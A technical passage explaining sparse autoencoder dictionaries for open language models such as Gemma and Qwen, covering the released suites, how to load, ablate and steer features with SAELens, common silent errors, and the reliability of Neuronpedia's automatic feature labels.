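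Lieberum and colleagues warn that researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. They mainly use the rise in the language model's prediction loss, which Bloom had also measured. The loss rises more for residual stream dictionaries than for attention and MLP ones, although all three reconstruct their activations about equally well. Everything that passes from earlier layers to later ones goes through the residual stream, whereas a single attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of it. A small rise in loss for an MLP dictionary may therefore partly reflect how little the model's predictions depend on that layer's exact output.

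The Gemma Scope team tested its dictionaries on passages of 1,024 tokens. The reconstruction error rose quickly over the first few tokens and then, for the residual stream, more and more slowly, without the sudden jump that Bloom's dictionaries showed after 128 tokens. Results were best on a collection of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The team suspects the cause was the training text, which was mostly English. Researchers who use Gemma Scope to study a model's other languages can expect a larger reconstruction error.

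Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better at the same L0, but they did not necessarily capture new concepts. Features often split instead, as Bricken and colleagues found with a base64 feature. To help others study this, the team released a series of dictionaries for one layer of each smaller model, doubling the width at each step and keeping the sparsity settings the same. Every dictionary in the 9B series contained a cluster of features that fire very often.

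Human raters judged JumpReLU, TopK and Gated features about equally easy to interpret, and a test with explanations written by a language model gave the same result. Both tests used only dictionaries of 131,072 features at three layers of the 9B model. They compared training methods, so they offer little help in choosing between the widths or layers in the release.

Nearly all of Gemma Scope covers base models, which only continue text, while many users want to study chat models. The Gemma Scope team had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations with both base and chat dictionaries. The base dictionaries raised the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat ones, but compared less favourably on reconstruction error. The team suggests that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that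 have little effect on the next token, though these could be the features that someone studying chat behaviour wants to find.

Lieberum and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as "still an immature technique". They know that every dictionary misses features that a wider one would capture, but can't say how many or how much this matters. They also leave open whether the features are the model's real concepts, or combinations that training prefers because they make the encoding sparser. They released Gemma Scope partly to help researchers answer such questions. The suite covers only three layers of the 27B model, so researchers can't use it to follow a computation through the whole model.

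### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced on 19 December 2025, extends the coverage to every layer of Gemma 3, a family of models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for Gemma Scope, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. It believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had by then deprioritized basic research on SAEs but hoped others would find the suite useful.

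The release has 12 dictionaries per layer for each of the ten models: at each of three sites, there are dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, each at two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider choice of dictionaries, with up to a million features for the residual stream. The team recommends these four layers for finding features related to a particular behaviour, and the sets that cover every layer for tracing circuits.

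McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, describe several changes to the training. They used Matryoshka training to reduce feature absorption, and they changed the sparsity penalty. In Gemma Scope the team had tried different values of λ to get different levels of sparsity. The new loss includes a target for the number of active features, written here as L*:

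Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/L*) (‖f‖₀ − L*)²

If the target is 50, a count of 50 adds nothing to the loss, a count of 40 or 60 adds 4λ, and a count of 100 adds 100λ. This pushes the dictionary towards the chosen sparsity from both sides. A second penalty applies to features that fire too often. An aggressive version removed every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens, which deals with the most extreme part of the cluster in Gemma Scope. Bloom had found most GPT-2 features that fired on 1% of tokens impossible to interpret.

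The chat dictionaries were also trained on different data from those in Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues had trained theirs on ordinary documents with chat formatting added at the start and end. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and trained on those conversations. They started from the finished base dictionaries instead of random weights, which made training faster and lets users compare a feature in the base dictionary with its counterpart in the chat dictionary to see what chat training changed.

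The release also includes crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers together, and cross-layer transcoders. The crosscoders cover four layers of each Gemma 3 model. The cross-layer transcoders cover all layers, but only for the 270M and 1B models. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the training time by starting from features in the single-layer dictionaries and skipping near-duplicates from later layers.

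Both suites have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt the dictionaries, even commercially, provided they give credit. The licence does not cover the language models. Gemma 2, for example, has a custom licence from Google.

### Dictionaries from other groups

OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2 small in June 2024, together with the TopK paper by Gao and colleagues. In October, a group at Fudan University released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It covers every layer and sublayer at two widths. The group wanted to save others from training the same dictionaries again, and it also released its training and visualisation tools.

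Goodfire, an interpretability company, released a dictionary for a much larger model, the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, but only for layer 50. The file holds 4.3 gigabytes of 32-bit numbers, which implies a width of about 65,000. Goodfire trained the dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations that it had earlier used for a Llama 3 8B dictionary, according to its release announcement. A companion dictionary covers layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the company's experience, steering works better with dictionaries that are narrower and sparser than usual, although these probably make worse classifiers.

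Goodfire also removed features it considered harmful, mostly ones for graphic descriptions of crime. It says it removed about 3.5% of the features for the 70B model and 30% for the 8B model, including dead features. Safety researchers can request the removed features. Anyone else who studies how these models handle violent text has an incomplete dictionary, and the contribution of the missing features ends up in the error term.

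Alibaba's suite is the closest to Gemma Scope in scale. Qwen (2026), the company's model team, announced it on 30 April. The accompanying report, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), lists seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Every layer of every model has two residual stream dictionaries, 544 in all, but the suite has none for attention or MLP outputs. The team trained the dictionaries on in-house data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly.

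The Qwen Team presents the suite as a set of tools for improving models. In one example, a Qwen3 model had mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were on that answer, found a strong one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. The team also uses features to compare benchmarks without running a panel of models. If most questions in a benchmark activate the same features, the benchmark is probably repetitive.

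David Chanin, who maintains SAELens, released Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 4 in June 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B*. They cover selected layers, such as layer 17 of the small E2B model and layer 30 of the 31B model. Neuronpedia's Hugging Face account also lists a repository of Qwen 3.5 dictionaries from Decode, Chanin's organisation.

| Releaser | Model | Sites | Widths | Date | Licence |
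|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (AI laboratory) | GPT-2 small | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, all layers | 32K, 128K | June 2024 | unconfirmed |
| Fudan University (academic group), Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B base | Every layer and sublayer | 32K, 128K | October 2024 | unconfirmed |
| Goodfire (company) | Llama 3.3 70B chat | Layer 50 | about 65K | around January 2025 | Llama 3.3 Community License |
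| Alibaba (company), Qwen Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, all layers | 32K to 128K | April 2026 | unconfirmed |
| David Chanin (Decode) | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B | Residual stream, selected layers | 65K, 131K | June 2026 | none declared |
| David Chanin (Decode) | Qwen 3.5 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | around May 2026 | unconfirmed |

Individuals have also trained complete sets of dictionaries. *gemma-loupe* covers all 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B with 49,152 features each and includes the texts that activate each feature most strongly. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* has the same width for the chat version, and its creator published each layer as soon as it was ready. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a larger model, but its creator trained each dictionary on only 110 million tokens, all from coding text. The least-trained Gemma Scope dictionaries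 used 36 times as many. An individual can now cover as many layers as a laboratory, at least for the residual stream, by using narrower dictionaries and much less data.

### Which models people can study

Lieberum and colleagues hoped that Gemma Scope would make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. A suite of dictionaries can draw researchers to a model because training a comparable suite is so expensive. A researcher who needs dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs of every layer can choose Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-2 small and start work immediately. With Llama 3.3 70B, the same researcher could study only one layer. Teaching material also draws researchers to the Gemma models. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, used Gemma Scope in its exercises and planned to switch to Gemma Scope 2. Dictionaries only partly explain the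 popularity of the models that have them for every layer, since these models also have open weights and most of them run on modest hardware.

How soon dictionaries follow a model's release has varied widely. Gemma Scope came out on the same day as Gemma 2 2B and about a month after the 9B model. A laboratory can start on dictionaries before it releases a model, while outsiders have to wait for the release. But Google's next suite came nine months after the main Gemma 3 models of March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen Scope came a year after Qwen3. Outsiders were faster with Llama. Llama Scope took about three months, and Goodfire's dictionary for a single layer of Llama 3.3 took about one. Google's documentation lists no official suite for Gemma 4, so Gemma 4 users depend on Chanin and the individual projects.

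Someone whose model has no dictionary can try one trained on a closely related model. The Gemma 2 results suggest that base dictionaries work reasonably well on chat models, but Chanin's base dictionaries failed on the chat version of Gemma 4 E4B. Andrew Tawfeek tested them in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* and found that the variance explained on ordinary web text was −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and the squared error at layer 7 was about 1,000 times larger than that guess would give.

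Tawfeek then continued training the three dictionaries on the chat model's activations for about 25 million tokens, about a fortieth of the 1 billion Chanin used in the original training. Variance explained rose to between 0.81 and 0.87, with about 100 features still active per token. This is one person's result on three layers, and Tawfeek has not yet measured how the repaired dictionaries affect the model's predictions. The result agrees with DeepMind's experience that starting from base dictionaries speeds up training. A public dictionary for a related model can therefore save most of the training, even when it fails at first.

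Tawfeek's tests also show that short, clean texts can make a release look better than it is. On seven such texts, the dictionaries Chanin made for the base model explained 87% to 89% of the variance in that model. On passages of 1,024 tokens, the layer 7 dictionary explained only 19%. Nearly all of the difference came from a few unusual tokens, which made up one in 1,000 but accounted for 88% of the squared error at that layer. Without them, the variance explained returned to 90%.

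Outsiders cannot train or run dictionaries on closed models such as Claude, Gemini and the recent GPT models behind ChatGPT. Dictionaries need a model's internal activations, and the developers of these models only let outsiders send in text and get text back. Anthropic and OpenAI have trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 but kept them private, which Lieberum and colleagues say makes it hard for other researchers to build on the work. If the companies published the dictionaries, outsiders could inspect the learned directions but would still need access to the models to run the dictionaries on new text.

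## Loading a dictionary and testing its features

Gemma 2 2B is a convenient model for a first experiment because it is small and has a Gemma Scope dictionary for every layer. Most SAELens examples use the residual stream dictionary at layer 12, which has 16,384 features. In the experiment, the user finds the features that are active on a sentence, checks how much of the activation they account for, and then changes one of them to see whether the model's output changes.

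### What the names select

To load a dictionary, the user gives SAELens a release, here "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical", and an identifier, "layer_12/width_16k/canonical". According to Google's page for this part of Gemma Scope, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, "2b-pt" stands for the 2B base model and "res" for the residual stream. Gemma Scope counts layers from zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth of 26. The dictionary takes its input from the residual stream just after that layer, at the hook point "blocks.12.hook_resid_post".

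Dictionaries with the same layer and width come in several sparsity levels. For the million-feature width at layer 12, Google lists versions with an L0 of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207. The "canonical" version is the one with an L0 closest to 100, here 107. For the 16,384-feature width, the canonical version has an L0 of 82, and Neuronpedia shows the same version. Google expects canonical dictionaries to be "reasonably useful for most tasks", but the choice depends only on L0, so a canonical dictionary hasn't necessarily beaten the others on any test.

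A list in SAELens maps the name "canonical" to a particular file. Anyone who reports results should give the L0 along with the name, because the feature numbering is separate in each file. Feature 1000 in the L0 82 version is unrelated to feature 1000 in a sparser version of the same width.

The memory a dictionary takes up depends mainly on its width, the number of features it has. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so the encoder and decoder of a 16,384-feature dictionary have 2,304 × 16,384 weights each, or about 75 million together. At 4 bytes per weight, that is 0.3 gigabytes. The million-feature dictionary at the same layer has 1,048,576 features, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m*. Its 4.8 billion weights take up 19 gigabytes, compared with 10 gigabytes for the language model itself, which has about 2.6 billion parameters.

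The output also grows with the dictionary, because SAELens returns a number for every feature on every token, including the zeros. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, the output takes 67 megabytes with the narrow dictionary and 4.3 gigabytes with the wide one. Switching to 16-bit numbers halves all these figures, and Lieberum and colleagues found that using them for both the model and the dictionary had a negligible effect on the results. At 16 bits, a full set of narrow residual stream dictionaries, one for each of the 26 layers, takes about 4 gigabytes.

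### Finding the active features

SAELens comes with HookedSAETransformer, an extension of the TransformerLens model class that can attach dictionaries to a model. The user loads Gemma 2 2B through it and runs a sentence such as "The capital of France is". At layer 12, the encoder turns each token's activation x into 16,384 feature strengths, of which about 80 are above zero on average. The user can sort the features by strength and print the top ten at the last token, where the model is about to predict the name of a city.

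A good first test is a feature whose behaviour is easy to predict. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled feature 12649 of this dictionary as the word "of" in various contexts. If the label is right, the feature should be active only on the third word of the sentence. The user can look up the other active features on Neuronpedia, which has a page with a label and example texts for each feature.

The directions dᵢ in Gemma Scope all have length 1, so a feature's strength is also the length of what it adds to the reconstruction. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives an average total strength of 532 per token and an average activation length of 149. That total works out to 6.6 per active feature, so most features account for a small part of the activation. The ranking also doesn't show which features the model uses to predict "Paris", and some of the strongest may only represent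 the word "is".

### Putting the reconstruction back

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths. On average, the reconstruction x̂ has a length of 138 and a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. It explains 75% of the variance. The error term, e = x − x̂, has a length of about 60, or 40% of the original activation. The reconstruction is 8% shorter than the original because parts of the activation are missing, not because of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. With these averages, making x̂ longer would not bring it closer to x.

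To find out how much the missing parts matter to the model, the user replaces x with x̂ at layer 12 and measures the prediction loss, as Bloom did for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia reports a loss of 2.94 without the dictionary and 3.05 with it, which means perplexity rises from about 19 to 21.

Neuronpedia also converts this result to a score of 0.99 out of 1, which sounds better than it is. The score compares the rise in loss with the damage from ablating the whole activation, which raises the loss to 12.44:

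(12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 0.99

The model would get a loss of 12.44 by guessing at random among its 256,000 tokens. Almost any reconstruction looks good compared with that, so the rise of 0.11 is more informative than the score.

### Ablating a feature

The simplest way to ablate feature i, which is to set its strength to zero, decode, and pass the result to the next layer, also discards the error term. The error term has a length of 60, about nine times that of an average active feature's contribution, so any change in the output could come mostly from the poor reconstruction rather than from ablating feature i.

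The solution is to add the error term back after the edit. Since x = x̂ + e, and zeroing feature i only removes fᵢdᵢ from x̂, the edited activation is:

x′ = (x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) + e = x − fᵢdᵢ

The user can therefore skip the decoder and subtract fᵢdᵢ from the original activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes several features at once this way. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) uses a longer method that stores the error term on a first run, then zeroes a feature on a second run, decodes, and adds the stored error back. Both methods give the same x′.

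The small dictionary from the first section, with three directions in two dimensions, shows the difference. For the activation (1.5, 0.87), its encoder detected only the first feature, and the reconstruction was (1.5, 0). Ablating that feature without the error term leaves (0, 0), so the second feature is lost too. Ablating it with the error term leaves (0, 0.87). The correct result is (−0.5, 0.87), the second feature alone. The error term halves the mistake but doesn't remove it, because the encoder also underestimated the first feature.

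In the France example, the user would record the logit for "Paris", ablate one of the ten strongest features, and see how far the logit falls. The user also needs a comparison, since removing almost anything may change the output a little. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares each set of features with the same number of random ones. With this dictionary, the random features should come from those active on the same token. Only about 0.5% of features are active on a given token, and ablating an inactive one changes nothing, so almost any active feature would look important compared with features chosen at random from the whole dictionary.

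A much larger fall in the logit than the random features produce is good evidence that the model uses that direction on this sentence. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the dictionary may have split the concept across several features or left part of it in the error term. *what is the functional role of sae errors* reports that error terms often account for a substantial share of the influence on the output, especially for complex or unusual prompts.

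### Steering with a feature

Ablation can only remove something that is already there. In steering, the user adds the feature's direction, whether or not the feature is active:

x′ = x + α dᵢ

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Too low a value has no visible effect, while too high a value makes the text degenerate, which the user may mistake for an effect of the concept. Suppose dᵢ is perpendicular to an activation of length 149. Steering with α = 30 turns the activation by 11 degrees and barely lengthens it, but α = 300 turns it by 64 degrees and more than doubles its length, so the later layers receive inputs very different from those they normally process.

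No single value of α suits every feature. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports steering experiments on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features, in which the researchers tried several values between 30 and 300 for each feature and kept the best. This search can be slow. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dictionary's weights could shorten it. They found that the similarity between a feature's direction and its neighbours partly predicts how much steering the feature needs, but the rank correlation never exceeded 0.55 in absolute value and weakened in late layers. At best, this helps a user decide which features to try first, but the user still has to search for α.

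Coefficients also don't carry over between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) sets their range from the average length of the activations at the steered layer. This length was 772 for its Gemma model, with a range of −400 to 400, and 35 for its Llama model, with a range of −10 to 10. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses coefficients of 8 to 14 for Llama and 200 to 1,200 for Gemma. The difference in the size of the activations probably explains much of this gap. The paper attributes it mainly to some dictionaries fixing the length of their directions at 1 while others don't, but this can't be the reason because its formula already divides by that length.

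Users can also set α to a multiple of the feature's highest observed strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses twice the maximum. Scaling α this way makes tests of strong and weak features more comparable, but the maximum depends on which texts the user has run.

Some researchers clamp a feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value c:

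x′ = x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

If c is 80 and the feature already has a strength of 30, clamping adds 50, while steering with α = 80 brings the total to 110. When the feature is inactive, the two methods have the same effect. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that clamping performed worse than addition on average with Gemma Scope dictionaries, although clamping improved markedly from the 2B model to the 9B model.

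Whichever method the user chooses, a random direction of the same length is a useful comparison. If the random direction changes the text in the same way, the user learns little about the feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* includes such runs and also tracks how much each edit changes the activation's length and direction.

### What the software automates

With HookedSAETransformer, the user doesn't have to intercept activations by hand. It finds the right place in the model from the dictionary's settings and makes the feature strengths available there as a new hook point, "hook_sae_acts_post". All of the edits above come down to changing numbers at that point:

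| Operation | What the next layer receives | In HookedSAETransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Splice | x̂ | Attach the dictionary |
| Splice with error term | x̂ + e = x | Attach it with use_error_term switched on |
| Ablate | x − fᵢdᵢ | Set strength i to 0, with the error term on |
| Clamp | x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ | Set strength i to c, with the error term on |
| Steer | x + α dᵢ | Add α to strength i, with the error term on |

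The error term is off by default. The ablation example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* leaves it off, so someone who copies the example and compares the result with the unmodified model will measure the combined effect of the ablation and the reconstruction error.

Users can attach a dictionary for a single run with `run_with_saes`, or use `add_sae` to keep it attached until they call `reset_saes`. If they forget to reset it, a later run that they think uses the unmodified model will still include the dictionary.

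The same dictionary works without TransformerLens because it is an ordinary PyTorch module that accepts any list of 2,304 numbers. With Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models, the user registers a function that copies the output of layer 12 during the run, then passes the copy to the encoder. With nnsight, the user can read or overwrite the same output inside a tracing block. SAELens has sample code for both. Its nnsight example ablates the ten strongest features on each token but writes the reconstruction back into the model without the error term. Subtracting those features' contributions from the original activation instead would keep the error term.

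SAELens stores W_dec as the transpose of the matrix in the formulas, so when steering by hand, the direction dᵢ is the row W_dec[i].

Gemma 3 needs a different class, SAETransformerBridge, which relies on a test version of TransformerLens. One release is named "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res" in SAELens but "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post" in the example on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, so copying the name from SAELens's own list is safest.

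### Mistakes that produce no error message

The residual stream has the same size after every layer, so the encoder accepts activations from the wrong layer and returns a list of features that may look reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with Hugging Face Transformers because its list of hidden states begins with the token embeddings. Item 12 in that list is the output of layer 11, and the dictionary needs item 13, the output of layer 12. The dictionary's metadata gives the correct hook point and often its Hugging Face name.

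Normalisation is harder to get right because the rules differ between dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues scaled all activations to an average squared length of 1 during training, but afterwards they built the scaling into the released weights. With C as the scaling factor, the new offsets and thresholds are:

b′_enc = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b′_dec = C b_dec

θ′ = C θ

Users should therefore give Gemma Scope raw activations. If they scale the activations down first, W_enc x becomes tiny while the offsets and thresholds stay the same, so the encoder returns nearly the same features for every token. Other dictionaries need normalised input. *olmo 3 7b think saes*, one user's collection for another open model, includes both kinds at the same layer.

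TransformerLens can cause a similar problem. By default it rewrites a model's weights while loading them, which can change the activations even though the model's predictions stay the same. SAELens's maintainers therefore recommend loading the model with from_pretrained_no_processing. The Gemma Scope transcoders are an exception because they were trained on a model with some of this rewriting applied, so users have to turn that part on.

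Gemma also needs a special token at the start of every text. The Gemma Scope team left this token out of the dictionary's training data, so the dictionary's output for that token is unreliable. The user should keep the token in the prompt but ignore it when counting features, because it can badly distort the average in a short prompt. If five tokens have 80 active features each and the special token has 2,000, the average L0 is 400 instead of 80. When splicing, it is safer to leave the original activation in place at that position, because later tokens can attend to it.

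Gemma Scope has no dictionaries trained on the 2B chat model, so anyone studying that model has to use the ones trained on the base model. Lieberum and colleagues found that these reconstruct the chat model's activations on user prompts well, but Tawfeek's results for Gemma 4 show that this doesn't hold for every model. The tokens that mark the start of a user's turn have much larger activations than other tokens, so including them in an average can make α too large for ordinary words.

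Prediction loss can also mislead. When Lieberum and colleagues spliced a dictionary trained on the base model into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the loss on user prompts sometimes fell. They explain that chat training teaches the model to write answers, not to predict what users type, so it isn't necessarily good at predicting user prompts. A lower loss on those prompts therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary has captured the activations well, and it is better to measure the loss on the model's own answers.

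Users can catch several of these mistakes before looking at any feature by comparing their results with Neuronpedia's figures for the layer 12 dictionary. On a few thousand tokens of ordinary web text, excluding the special token, L0 should be around 80, the variance explained around 75%, and the rise in loss around 0.1. Large deviations suggest a problem with the layer, the scaling or the choice of file. If the user forgets to subtract the average activation when computing the total variance, the variance explained comes out at about 85% for the same reconstruction.

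## Neuronpedia's feature pages, search and automatic labels

SAELens identifies features by number and reports how strongly each one activates, but it doesn't explain what they respond to. For a user who finds feature 16006 active on a sentence, the quickest way to find out is to look it up on Neuronpedia, which has pages for tens of millions of dictionary features. A page can show texts that activate the feature, the output tokens it makes more likely, and a short description written by a language model. The description is often the least reliable part of the page, although it is the easiest to read.

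### From a neuron game to a research site

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. As Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, he combined data and code from OpenAI with data from Neuroscope, Nanda's earlier collection of material on neurons. To get the public to explain the neurons, he then turned the site into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron and wrote down what they had in common, and a language model scored each answer. Lin hoped to use the results to train models to explain neurons accurately.

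Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the scoring often ignored context. If a neuron responded to "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" could score higher than one that mentioned the colour.

Lin decided that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, on Bloom's advice, he closed it and rebuilt the site for interpretability researchers. The game had included a few thousand dictionary features from Cunningham and colleagues, but Bloom's 12 dictionaries for GPT-2 small, released that February, had about 295,000 in total. That was too many to read through, so researchers needed a way to look features up and search them.

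### Building a dashboard

Anthropic designed feature dashboards for its own dictionaries, and Callum McDougall wrote an open version that Neuronpedia adopted. Most of a dashboard comes from running the model on a large amount of text. For the Gemma 2 2B dictionary at layer 12, Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, from the Pile, a public text collection. The encoder computes the strength of all 16,384 features on every token. The dashboard software stores the passages on which each feature is strongest, with the strength on each token. It also counts how often each feature is active, and the dashboard shows this frequency as the feature's density.

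The list of favoured output tokens requires no text. The program multiplies the feature's direction by W_U, the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to turn the residual stream into logits:

change in logits = W_U dᵢ

The tokens with the highest values are those the feature raises most, and those with the lowest values are the ones it suppresses. This calculation covers only the feature's direct effect. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, any of the 13 layers after layer 12 can use a layer 12 feature to change the output in other ways. The list is therefore usually more informative for features in late layers than in early ones.

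The amount of text and the length of its passages also limit what the page can show. One Gemma 3 27B feature, which Neuronpedia labels "the concept of drift", is active on 0.004% of tokens. Its dashboard uses 122 million tokens, mostly from chat data, so there were roughly 5,000 activations to choose from. A run of 4.7 million tokens would have produced about 190. Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, so a feature that depends on something several hundred tokens earlier may hardly appear in a dashboard built from passages of 128 tokens.

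### Reading and testing one feature

GPT-4o-mini labeled feature 16006 of the layer 12 dictionary "phrases related to descriptions of cities that emphasize their vibrancy and activity". The feature has a density of 0.251%, which means it activates on about one token in 400. Bloom found most features with densities above one in 100 impossible to interpret, and this one is well below that. But its density seems high for the label. The Pile contains a great deal of code, science and law, and one token in 400 is unlikely to belong to a description of a lively city. Either the label is too narrow, or the feature also responds to other things, perhaps weakly.

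The favoured tokens include "WebServlet", "IsContent" and a Japanese phrase about footnotes, and none of the top ones has an obvious connection with cities. The label may still be right, because a feature in a middle layer may act mostly through later layers. The drift feature is easier to interpret because its ten most favoured tokens include "drifted", "drifts" and "driftwood", though several of the ten have nothing to do with drift.

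The next step is to read the activating texts, including weaker ones. The strongest examples may all come from travel writing while the feature also responds to restaurants, festivals or busy offices. The user can then type new text into the page, and a server runs the model and the dictionary on it and shows the feature's strength on each token. A few contrasting sentences are more useful than many similar ones:

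- "The old port is full of bars, music and street life" fits the whole label.
- "The city lies on the east bank of the river" has a city but no liveliness.
- "The classroom was buzzing with activity" has liveliness but no city.

If the feature activates strongly on the classroom sentence but not on the river sentence, it probably represents liveliness, and GPT-4o-mini included cities in the label because most of the examples were about them. If it activates only on the port sentence, that is limited evidence for the label. The user can also steer the model from the page, adding the feature's direction to check whether the model then writes about lively cities.

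### How a language model writes and scores a label

GPT-4o-mini labelled feature 16006 with a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons in 2023. A program selects passages that strongly activate the feature and lists each token with the feature's activation strength on that token. From this list, the language model writes a short description of what the active tokens have in common.

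In the original scoring method, which Cunningham and colleagues used, a second language model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature activates. This takes a lot of computing and works well only with a capable model.

Researchers at EleutherAI replaced the predicted strengths with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model reads a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens highlighted, and the model decides whether the feature should be active on those tokens. For the fuzzing score, Neuronpedia uses 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 that don't activate it, with random tokens highlighted. The score is the average of the success rates on the two groups:

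Score = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)

P and N are the numbers of activating and non-activating passages, and TP and TN are how many of each the model judges correctly. If the model uses a label to accept 80 of 100 activating passages and reject 90 of 100 non-activating ones, the label scores 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5.

EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with the new methods would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Open models wrote and scored labels somewhat less well than the best closed ones.

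### Changing the prompt

A language model that sees only the activating tokens labels features poorly when they mainly influence the next token. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a prompt that also lists the output tokens the feature promotes most and the tokens immediately after its strongest activations. The model looks for a pattern in each list and must answer in a few words.

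With the old prompt, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled one Gemma 2 2B feature "citation numbers". In every example, the token after the strongest activation was the number 8, and the new prompt produced the label "say 8". The feature's favoured output tokens were unrelated to 8, so they would not have revealed this. Favoured output tokens did help with another feature, which the old prompt had described as a mixture of locations, political words and code. They were all cities, and the new label is "cities".

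Lin chose these examples to demonstrate the method, so they don't show how often it improves a label. He expected the prompt to do worse on subtle patterns spread over longer texts, because it often lists single tokens without their context. He had not found such a case.

In November 2025 Neuronpedia replaced many Gemma Scope labels using a different prompt, designed for newer models that reason before answering. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* lists the relabeled layers. For the narrow Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, these were 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24, so this update did not relabel feature 16006 at layer 12.

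Newer labels sit alongside the old ones, and they can disagree completely. Neuronpedia has three for feature 12869 at layer 16:

| Language model | Label |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, old prompt | academic and professional actions related to analysis and research |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, newer prompt | Tokens following common verbs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, newer prompt | design, making money, answer questions, exchange information |

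None of the three labels has a score, so readers have no basis on the page for preferring one. The feature's density is 1.053%, just above Bloom's limit of 1%, and the feature may have no single meaning. The newer prompts also make labels harder to check. If a prompt includes the favoured tokens, their agreement with the resulting label is weak evidence that the label is right. This may apply to the drift feature, whose label also came from a newer prompt.

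### How good the labels are

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers assess the labels of all 16,384 features in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. Each feature had 20 example texts from Neuronpedia and labels from three language models. By the researchers' totals, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, and another 43% to 46% had activating texts with no coherent pattern. For most of the remaining features, the labels missed a pattern in the texts.

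These percentages are rough, because each researcher gave a final verdict on only about 100 features and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 features. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the researchers' own verdicts averaged 0.63 and the classifier's only 0.26. The reference set is not an independent standard, because one of the team made it with help from Claude. Of the features they judged themselves, the researchers found 47%, 47% and 58% well explained, but the software had picked many of these features because they were hard to classify. A newcomer can reasonably assume that a label from such a dictionary has about an even chance of being good.

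Automatic scores don't reliably identify the bad half. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by score thresholds alone, they classified 58% of the features that lacked a coherent pattern as well explained.

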